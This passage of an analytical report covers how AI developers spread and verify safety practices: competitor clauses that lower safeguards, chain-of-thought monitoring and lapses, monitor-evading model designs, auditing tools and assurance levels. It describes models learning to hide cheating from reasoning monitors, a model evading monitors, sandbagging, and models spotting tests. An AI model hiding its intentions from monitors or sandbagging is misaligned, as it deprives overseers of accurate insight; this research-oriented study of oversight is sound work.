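Staff may also have carried the idea between companies. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers still move between the leading American developers. This could help explain why those developers think alike, but it is less likely to explain why Naver in South Korea or G42 adopted frameworks. Nobody appears to have traced a framework to a particular hire.

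A company that mainly feared looking worse than its competitors would publish a document and keep the expensive parts vague. The low scores fit that motive, but a company trying to satisfy a government while spending little would do the same. Most plausibly, METR and Anthropic supplied the template, and governments then got most of the other developers to publish something.

### Clauses that lower safeguards to match a competitor

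Developers often assess a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to some baseline. Using the world before AI models as the baseline measures what the technology has changed, but using a competitor's model makes that competitor's weak safeguards a reason to weaken one's own. Williams and colleagues found that at least six developers' frameworks refer to competitors' models as a baseline, explicitly or implicitly.

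Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

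Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but can still lower its security if publicly available models are about as capable and less well protected. Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with what is publicly available, which may include competitors' models.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025 and attached the most conditions. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are stronger.

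There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If a terrorist can get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model, refusing to give it may protect very few people, and safeguards cost money and time. Williams and colleagues reply that a company would have to establish three things before relying on this argument, and that each is difficult:

1. The competitor's model really has the dangerous capability. Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, and it knows much less about other companies' models.
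2. The competitor's safeguards really are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and different techniques can work equally well.
3. Total risk would not rise. Criminals may not know about the weaker model, may find it hard to switch, or may do more damage by using both. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, become more common as more people use poorly protected models. If two models each have a 1 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2 per cent, assuming the two risks are independent.

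These clauses make distrust between competitors more dangerous. A developer that wrongly dismisses a rival's safety claims usually just misses a chance to learn, but under a competitor clause the same mistake can give it a reason to weaken its own protections. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate those of competitors. A company that believed a rival's claims about capability but doubted its claims about safety would consider the first two points settled.

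OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation, which offers some protection against this. Tests like those Anthropic and OpenAI ran on each other's models in 2025 could help with that confirmation, but both companies relaxed some filters for those tests, so the results did not cover all the safeguards that ordinary users faced.

Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each consider a 5 per cent rise in total risk too small to matter. If each lowers its safeguards once and adds the full 5 per cent, total risk rises by about 28 per cent (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28).

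None of the six developers appears to have announced using such a clause, but five of them added theirs in the six months after Anthropic widened its exception. They may have copied Anthropic, or all wanted the same freedom.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rewrites in 2026

Anthropic had also promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to make it safe, but it dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reported that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

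In the policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. This may be true, but a company that wanted to keep selling new models would make the same argument. The 2024 clause at least required a particular competitor to pass, or be about to pass, a particular threshold. The new argument depends on a prediction about what competitors would do during a pause, which is much harder to check.

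In exchange, Anthropic promised a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with outside review. The August 2026 report that METR later found had understated AI progress appears to be one of these risk reports. Outsiders now have more information to examine, but no longer a firm promise. By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

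One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. The weakening had begun earlier, with the competitor clauses that Anthropic and then other developers adopted from October 2024. Stelling and colleagues did credit Anthropic with explaining its 2026 change at length. xAI had replaced "would" with "may" in parts of its framework without a clear justification.

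Later that year, Anthropic paused some training after the break-ins without waiting for an agreement among competitors, which weakens its argument a little. But that pause was short and partial, so it doesn't show that the company could sustain a long one.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the document dates from 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. That month, a possible Critical rating under the old framework led OpenAI to pause work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

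Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. A competitor without such monitoring can use that computing power for its products. If OpenAI keeps its competitor clause in the new framework, it will have a growing financial reason to invoke the clause.

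## How a warning about training on a model's written reasoning spread

Developers keep most details of training secret, so outsiders have a much harder time seeing whether a company has taken advice about how to train its models than whether it has published a safety framework.

Developers use automatic monitors to read the reasoning that models write before they answer, called a chain of thought (CoT), and to flag signs of misbehaviour. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned against also penalising a model during training whenever its reasoning reveals bad intentions. They found that a model trained this way can learn to keep its intentions out of the text and misbehave anyway.

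### How the penalty backfires

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and models that learn to cheat for a higher score often write in their reasoning that they are cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives "Let's hack" as an example, and cites Baker's work as evidence that a monitor can catch more cheating if it reads the reasoning than if it sees only the model's actions.

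Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model earns 0.4 points on average for an honest attempt at a hard task and 1 point for a successful cheat. If the developer deducts 1 point whenever the model's reasoning mentions cheating, open cheating earns nothing and honest work still earns 0.4, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 1. The penalty therefore encourages the model to hide its cheating more than it encourages honest work.

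OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) restates the finding and gives it as the reason the company has kept a policy against grading the reasoning directly. OpenAI expects that enough grading would make the reasoning less useful to a monitor, though a small amount may do no visible harm.

Rivals had little reason to suspect OpenAI's motives, because the problem affected OpenAI's own models as much as theirs and the finding didn't advertise a product. Any company that trains reasoning models could also repeat the experiment.

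### A paper signed by competitors

In July 2025 Korbak and colleagues asked the whole industry to act on the concern. Of the paper's 41 authors, 25 worked for AI developers: eleven for Google DeepMind, six for OpenAI, five for Anthropic, and one each for Meta, Amazon and Magic. The two lead authors came from the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The three senior authors were Baker of OpenAI and one researcher each from Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

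An engineer at Google who might have discounted a warning from OpenAI could now read a similar one from eleven colleagues. But the authors wrote as individuals, so their employers had made no commitments, and none of them worked for xAI or a Chinese developer. The paper also made arguments beyond simply endorsing the warning, so it is impossible to tell how much of its influence came from who wrote it and how much from what it said.

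Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why reading a model's reasoning can work. First, models need to write out intermediate results and read them back during longer calculations. This is because nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, which can do only a limited number of steps in sequence for each fragment of text it produces. Second, models tend to reason in writing even when they don't need to, though training could remove this tendency.

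They asked developers to do three things:

1. Develop standard tests of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, a property they call monitorability.
2. Publish the results in system cards.
3. Take the results into account when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

They did not ask for a ban on grading reasoning. They thought a developer might be justified in doing it if it made a model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor. They also declined to recommend that companies show the reasoning to users, because doing so would put them under pressure to make it look harmless.

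The first request has had some response. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), which builds on Baker's work and the joint paper, proposes measures that are inexpensive to run. They assess whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether it includes what the model needed to reach its answer. In April 2026 OpenAI released most of the datasets from its own tests, along with code for a different measure (Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026). Companies' scores will be hard to compare until developers agree on a measure.

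### What developers say they do

The table shows what six developers have said in public about grading a model's reasoning during training.

| Developer | Stated practice | Disclosed lapses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Policy against grading reasoning directly (restated May 2026) | Several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | Refrains from training on reasoning (October and December 2025, April 2026) | Opus 4, Opus 4.6 (two separate errors), Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview (latest disclosure April 2026) |
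| Google DeepMind | Nothing by autumn 2025, and nothing apparent since | None apparent |
| xAI | Nothing by autumn 2025, and nothing apparent since | None apparent |
| Meta | Nothing apparent | None apparent |
| DeepSeek | Rewarded reasoning for keeping to one language and checked it for harmful content (January 2025) | None apparent |

DeepSeek described its practice in the paper on its R1 model two months before OpenAI published its finding, so DeepSeek was not ignoring a rival's warning.

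The other companies' silence is only weak evidence that they don't follow the advice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks a company is as likely to follow it as not. If half of the companies that follow the advice say so, and those that don't follow it say nothing, a company's silence lowers the reader's estimate only from 50 per cent to 33 per cent. Google DeepMind had more authors on the joint paper than any other organisation, so it would be odd to conclude that its researchers reject the idea. They may follow the advice without mentioning it, or the company may treat its training methods as a trade secret.

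An omission from a system card does not necessarily mean that a developer has changed its policy. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, discussed at length whether the model's reasoning was faithful but did not say whether Anthropic had trained on that reasoning, and outsiders complained. The card for Claude Haiku 4.5 addressed the question the next month. The card for Opus 4.5 left it out again until 5 December, when Anthropic added a line saying that it continued to avoid such training.

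Anthropic seems to have changed its practice at some point. In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic mentions that some of its early models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. It now avoids this because grading the reasoning could make its safety tests misleading. Anthropic may have adopted OpenAI's finding, perhaps through the five employees who signed the joint paper, but its researchers could also have reached the same conclusion themselves.

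### Both companies break their own rule

In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the grading software access to Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8 per cent of its reinforcement learning episodes. The episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and maths tasks. The error had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether the error had changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

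Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) counts this as the third such incident. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of Opus 4, apparently because staff were unsure whether they were supposed to avoid doing so. A separate error near the end of Opus 4.6's training had affected fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples.

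Redwood Research suggested that someone at Anthropic could have caught the largest error by inspecting 100 random samples of what the graders received. If 8 per cent of samples are faulty, the chance that all 100 look fine is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of finding the smaller error. Redwood Research estimated that a process to prevent most such mistakes would take a couple of person-weeks to build.

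Cost therefore doesn't explain the lapses well. Redwood Research offered a better explanation, that protecting the model's reasoning was not a top priority for Anthropic because it relied little on reading that reasoning when it argued that the model was safe. Anthropic wrote that it had little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete account of its reasoning. A company can believe a rival's finding and still do little about it if its safety case rests on something else.

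Redwood Research praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed, but OpenAI soon disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman (2026) publicised the analysis on 8 May. OpenAI said a new automated system had found the problem. Anthropic's disclosure a month earlier may have prompted the search, as OpenAI's disclosure of a break-in prompted Anthropic to run a search that July. But OpenAI may already have been building the system.

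OpenAI showed Redwood Research an early draft of its report on accidentally grading models' written reasoning during training, and changed the draft in response to criticism. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) describes OpenAI's two main reasons for thinking the error had done little damage. Graders that saw the reasoning gave much the same scores as those that didn't, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

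The reviewer mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed 80 per cent of the extra concern the error had caused. The remaining concern was about effects too rare for OpenAI's averages to detect. The affected grader had scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model revealed a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of those, and the grader penalised only those cases, the penalty would apply to about one attempt in 67,000 overall. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Training might involve so many attempts that even such a rare penalty could teach the model to stop revealing the goal, while its overall monitorability score stayed the same.

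An outsider could not rule this out without knowing how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, which is commercially sensitive. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that the scenario was unlikely but could not explain why. The reviewer found OpenAI's case very reasonable if the missing facts were favourable, but "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence to reassure people.

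Redwood Research was harder on Anthropic than on OpenAI, but the reason may be what each company had done rather than which company it was. Anthropic had made the mistake repeatedly, while OpenAI had built a system to detect it and had studied the consequences in more detail. OpenAI had also consulted Redwood Research before publishing, and the reviewer hoped to do more work of this kind for AI companies, which may have softened the tone. Redwood Research already knew the idea, since two of its staff had signed the joint paper.

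Both companies say they have adopted the advice, and OpenAI has done the most to enforce it. Neither appears to require compliance before releasing a model, and OpenAI was already selling the affected models when it found the error.

### A design that rivals may copy

Developers can make reasoning harder to monitor without grading it. Korbak and colleagues had warned about new designs that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had used one such technique, the looped Transformer, in GPT-6 Astra. A looped Transformer can do more steps of reasoning between words because it passes its work through the same layers several times.

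The experts Fortune spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the joint paper, told OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that "even if OpenAI doesn’t go further", others might. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

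Gizmodo pointed out that Pachocki had also signed the joint paper. OpenAI did follow the paper's second request, by reporting that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI still calls preserving monitorability "a core goal" of its research. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki as writing that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

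Competitors have a stronger commercial reason to copy the looped design than to copy OpenAI's practice of leaving reasoning out of its grading. Fortune describes the design as more efficient, so a company that refuses it may fall behind. Leaving reasoning out of grading brings no benefit that customers would notice, and outsiders can't easily check whether a company does it.

### Petri, a practice spread as software

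Anthropic spread another safety practice by giving away the software for it. In October 2025 it released Petri, a public version of the kind of automated auditor it had used on OpenAI's models that summer. Petri uses one model to test another in invented conversations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s AI safety tool Petri uses autonomous agents to study model behavior* (2025) reported that Anthropic had tried it on 14 leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and its own Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found problems in every one.

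A rival that doubts these results can run Petri on the same models, read the conversations, and change the scenarios if it thinks they favour Claude. A rival can also test whether advice about training is sound, but it cannot see whether Anthropic follows that advice.

Britain's AI Security Institute is the clearest example of a Petri user outside Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the institute built tests with a pre-release version and used them on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) adds 70 scenarios and results for newer models, and mentions further research with the tool, including more from the institute. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

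It is unclear whether any rival developer reports Petri results for its own models. A company could use the tool privately or borrow its scenarios for its own software. It might also avoid publishing scores on a competitor's test, especially when that competitor has already published results for the same models.

In May 2026 Anthropic handed its AI testing tool, Petri, to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Rivals can now use Petri without depending on Anthropic to maintain it. A new add-on called Dish gives them another reason to use it. Models can often tell that they are being tested, and Anthropic says Dish makes this harder by running tests with the standing instructions and surrounding software that the model has in real use. Each developer has the fullest access to these for its own models, so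 OpenAI could run a more realistic test of GPT-6 Astra than Anthropic could.

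## Making a safety claim checkable by people who distrust its author

A developer can reassure sceptical competitors by giving them something to check, but stronger evidence usually costs it more in money, security or secrets.

### From a bare statement to an outside investigation

A bare statement, such as Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign, shows only what the company is willing to claim in public. Such a statement is easy to make, and readers have to trust that it is true.

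If a company describes its method, readers can look for flaws in it, as they could with OpenAI's scheming tests. They still have to trust that the company followed the method and reported all the results. A detailed description can also show attackers what the company didn't test.

When a company releases its test code, rivals can see exactly what it measured and run the same tests on their own models, as they can with Anthropic's Petri. But the code doesn't show that the company's published scores came from it. Releasing the test questions also makes them less useful, because developers can train on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that in fields such as biology, the questions and answers may be too dangerous to publish.

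A sceptic who can download the model can repeat the test on her own equipment without having to trust the author. A Chinese engineer could check the American government's figures on DeepSeek this way. Tests run through an API provide weaker evidence, since the company can change the filters, the system prompt or the model itself between tests. But the company gives up little by offering API access, whereas releasing the weights lets competitors build on its work and lets anyone remove the safeguards.

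Outsiders need records to check an incident report, because they can't replay an event such as the attack on Hugging Face by questioning a public model. Redacted transcripts show what a model wrote and did at particular moments, but readers have to trust the company's choice of extracts and its reasons for the cuts. Publishing more of the transcripts may expose victims' data or the company's training methods.

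A third-party evaluator with access to the logs and models can look for what the company left out. METR and Redwood Research used such access to correct OpenAI's explanation of its agents' motives, though OpenAI had chosen the period they studied. Readers must then trust the evaluator's skill and honesty, and still assume that the company handed over complete records.

This kind of access takes up staff time and creates a risk of leaks. Competitors particularly worry, as Brundage and colleagues mention, that an evaluator working for several developers could carry information from one to another. Companies planning a merger have a similar problem and often use "clean teams", whose members may see confidential material but take no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. AI developers could also require evaluators to work on company premises or on monitored computers.

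### Proving that a test took place

Cryptography offers a way to prove a test result without showing anyone the model. A typical scheme has four steps:

1. **Commit to the model.** The developer combines the model's weights with a secret random number, scrambles them with a one-way function, and publishes the short result, C. Nobody can work backwards from C to the weights, and the developer can't find different weights that would produce the same C.
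2. **Run the test.** The developer puts n questions to the model and grades the answers by a public rule. The score is s = (1/n) × Σ g(xᵢ, M(xᵢ)), where M(xᵢ) is the model's answer to question xᵢ, and g is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. The developer must also fix any random choices in advance, or it could rerun the model until it got a better score.
3. **Publish a proof.** The developer converts the whole calculation into equations and uses them to produce a proof that it knows weights which match C and give the score s. If the proof is "zero-knowledge", it reveals nothing else about the weights.
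4. **Verify it.** Anyone can run a short program on C, the questions, the score and the proof. If the developer made up the score, the program will almost certainly reject the proof.

The sceptic has to trust the mathematics and the program that checks the proof, but not the developer's word about the score. The developer bears most of the cost, because producing a proof takes far more computing than the calculation it covers. To use invented numbers, if it took 10,000 times as much, a test of short questions that costs $10 to run would cost $100,000 to prove, and a long test of agents that costs $50,000 to run would cost $500 million. At those prices, a developer could afford to prove its score on the short test, but not on the kind of test in which agents broke into other companies' systems.

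Special hardware can do a similar job with much less computing. Some chips have a sealed area, called a secure enclave, and can sign a record of the program and model that ran inside it, a process called attestation. The sceptic checks the signature but has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the chip. For the most demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest taking some of the hardware apart to look for tampering.

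An enclave can also let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with PySyft software on NVIDIA chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

Neither a proof nor an attestation shows that the test was a good one. A developer could ask its model 100 questions about gardening and prove that it gave no dangerous answers. It could also run several relevant tests and report only the best result. Suppose a filter stops 90 per cent of attacks, and the developer tries it on ten different sets of 20 attacks. The filter has a 12 per cent chance of stopping every attack in a given set (0.9²⁰), and a 73 per cent chance of doing so in at least one of the ten. A proof of that perfect score would be valid even if the developer never mentioned the other nine sets, so a proof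 would not prevent the selective testing that weakened the seller's report in the earlier Bayes example.

An outsider can prevent a developer from picking tests that favor its model by choosing the questions after the developer has committed to the model. Alternatively, the developer can publish its test plan in advance, as researchers do when they preregister a study. Someone still has to judge whether the questions resemble real use and whether the model might be "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

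The proof also covers only the model that the developer committed to. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion that is right about what an auditor examined but wrong about the company's overall risks. A developer might prove that its public model is well protected while running a riskier version internally. Even a perfect proof about OpenAI's public products would not have helped anyone foresee the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

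### Four levels of assurance

In 2020 Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which became a starting point for later work on this problem. They argued that developers should go beyond statements of principle and make claims that others could verify. Their suggestions included outside audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and secure hardware.

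The 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues turns the idea into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The costs in the table are their rough estimates, and the last column shows when they thought, as of January 2026, each level would be possible.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Cost | What it can still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
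| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, past incidents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
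| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, and safety decisions as the company makes them | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as sabotage of the monitoring | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident logs, attested hardware and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

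An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, while an AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the model under audit is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Both levels are designed to catch mistakes rather than lies. They might satisfy a competitor who suspects a developer of carelessness, but not one who suspects it of hiding something. In high-stakes situations, even AAL-3 would not be enough for a reader who thinks the company would deceive its auditors whenever it could. AAL-4 is meant for such readers. Brundage and colleagues call it "treaty-grade" and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety, though they considered it infeasible when they wrote.

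Real investigations don't always fit the AAL scale. METR and Redwood Research saw more of OpenAI's raw records than an AAL-1 auditor normally would, but had much less time.

For companies that spend billions of dollars on computing, a few million a year is not much, so secrecy is probably the bigger obstacle. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. Otherwise, a company could do better by hiding a problem than by letting the auditor find it. (Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, which would get more work if developers adopted the proposal.)

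### Embedded evaluators and external auditors

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to hosting "embedded evaluators", outsiders from organisations such as METR with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They are to check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable.

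Sam Altman said the proposal was a good idea and that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto noted that some readers suspected it was marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. Altman had made a similar accusation over Mythos Preview, but he could support this proposal without trusting Anthropic's motives or believing any of its claims about its models. He may also not have wanted Anthropic to be the only company that let evaluators in.

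By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). OpenAI's agreements to show source code and training data to METR and three other organisations partly fulfil Altman's promise. Whether they amount to employee-like access depends on details such as whether evaluators can follow up on something they notice without asking permission.

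Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But those supervisors work for the regulator, and the bank can't dismiss them. Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily and could withdraw it. Amodei has since proposed that the law require embedded evaluators, which would remove this weakness if the law also stopped companies from dismissing evaluators they disliked.

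On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI gave the US government a broader but looser promise by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: the company sets up internal controls on its models, an internal team checks them, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

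The White House set dates after officials met the companies on 3 December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Their minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, when they also aim to have had a board committee review their compliance. The auditors may therefore start work before the companies have set the standards they are supposed to meet.

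Under the accord, the auditor checks whether a company's controls are operating as intended, but not whether they are strong enough. A company could pass with a weak filter that worked as designed. The auditor's reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them. An auditor might find serious faults and get them fixed without giving a competitor any more reason to believe the company.

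### Who pays the auditor, and who lets her in

Critics can object that people who distrust a developer have reason to distrust an auditor who depends on it for money or access. Brundage and colleagues largely accept this, noting that companies' freedom to choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries. Paying the auditor the same fee whatever the result doesn't solve the problem, because the auditor may still want to be hired again, and even an unpaid evaluator may want to be invited back.

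An audit is weaker when the auditor depends on the company it audits, but it can still be useful. In the earlier Bayes example, if dependence on the seller raised the neutral laboratory's rate of false approvals from 10 to 30 per cent, its report would still raise a reader's belief from 0.5 to 0.75, compared with 0.67 on the seller's word alone. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report in November shows that an evaluator can risk a company's goodwill, though one case doesn't show how often evaluators hold back criticism.

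Brundage and colleagues propose several rules borrowed from financial auditing. Auditors would not sell consulting to the companies they audit and would have to wait before taking a job at one. They would disclose financial ties, and lead auditors would own no shares in the company. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.

Some of these rules will be hard to apply in such a small industry. Other fields often treat a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees as a threat to its independence. If an auditor's only clients were the accord's six signatories and each paid the same, each would provide nearly 17 per cent. Many experts who could do the work also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would let these experts help with narrow technical questions if they disclosed their holdings.

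At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the developer would have to pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want progress by the end of 2026 on alternative ways of paying auditors, which is also the deadline for the accord's signatories to hire their auditors. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created to oversee company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. This body could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

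Governments can fund the testing. In May CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements*. The Decoder reported that Amodei has called for mandatory outside testing, with a government agency able to block dangerous models. A publicly funded auditor doesn't need to please a client, but a reader in Beijing may still trust CAISI less than a private firm that OpenAI pays.

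For AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest several audit teams that are selected independently and share no sources of support. Readers who distrust one team could rely on another. A company that wanted a false result would have to deceive or influence every team, which would be expensive, and each additional team might reveal the attempt.

No arrangement for choosing or paying auditors can settle a disagreement about what counts as safe enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls the standard Anthropic wants its competitors to match "still woefully inadequate". Even if an auditor confirmed that Anthropic fully meets that standard, he would have no reason to change his mind.

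## Sharing findings through neutral bodies

A neutral body can confirm that one developer's claim is sound, as an auditor does, and can also pass findings from that developer to the others, so that a company can learn of a danger without relying on a competitor's word. The body might remove the publisher's name from a finding, combine the finding with those from other companies, or check it and issue it under the body's own name.

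Removing the name from a finding keeps readers from dismissing it because a rival wrote it, but also from discounting it when they should. In the earlier invented example of a filter, the reader's belief rose to 0.90 when the neutral laboratory reported success and to 0.67 when the seller did. If she sees one of these reports without a name and thinks either source equally likely, the chance of a false success is 0.275, the average of 0.1 and 0.45. Her belief then rises to 0.77, which is too high if the report came from the seller and too low if it came from the laboratory.

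Anonymity also makes admissions of failure less convincing, because an anonymous admission does its author little harm. In the same example, the company's admission that its filter had failed raised belief to 0.97. If anonymity increased the chance of a true admission from 0.3 to 0.9 and of a false one from 0.01 to 0.1, belief would rise only to 0.90. Readers would trust each report a little less but learn of three times as many real failures, which is probably worthwhile. A go-between can reduce false reports by identifying the author before removing the name.

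Pooling can reveal a pattern that no single company sees. If five developers each notice a strange failure once, each may put it down to chance, but someone who sees all five reports probably won't. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites the Closed Claims Project in medicine, which turned data from malpractice claims into advice for doctors, and credits it with helping to sharply reduce deaths. However, a pooled report may be less alarming than a single named case. METR's pooled report of May 2026 apparently did not prompt the kind of search that OpenAI's disclosure set off at Anthropic.

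When a body issues findings under its own name, readers have to trust that body instead of the developer. This helps only if they trust it more, and a Chinese company may not trust the US government's testers more than it trusts the developer.

### How American aviation does it

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

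The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a programme for reporting such mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which knew about aviation and could not punish anyone, began collecting the reports instead through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Analysts read the reports and may phone the writer for more detail. Afterwards they send back the strip of the form with the writer's name on it, and remove other details that could identify the people or companies involved. The public database gives the month of an incident and a six-hour block of the day, but not the exact date or the airline.

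The writer can also use the returned strip to prove they filed a report. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA may still record a violation but won't normally fine the pilot or suspend the licence. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or anyone found to have broken the rules in the previous five years.

ASRS sends alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and to others who can fix them, such as airports and manufacturers. It also publishes a monthly newsletter with lessons from recent reports.

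The best evidence that ASRS works is that people have sent it well over a million reports. NASA says it has never exposed the identity of anyone who sent one. It is much harder to show that ASRS has prevented crashes, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. The number of reports also doesn't measure how common a danger is, since people choose what to report.

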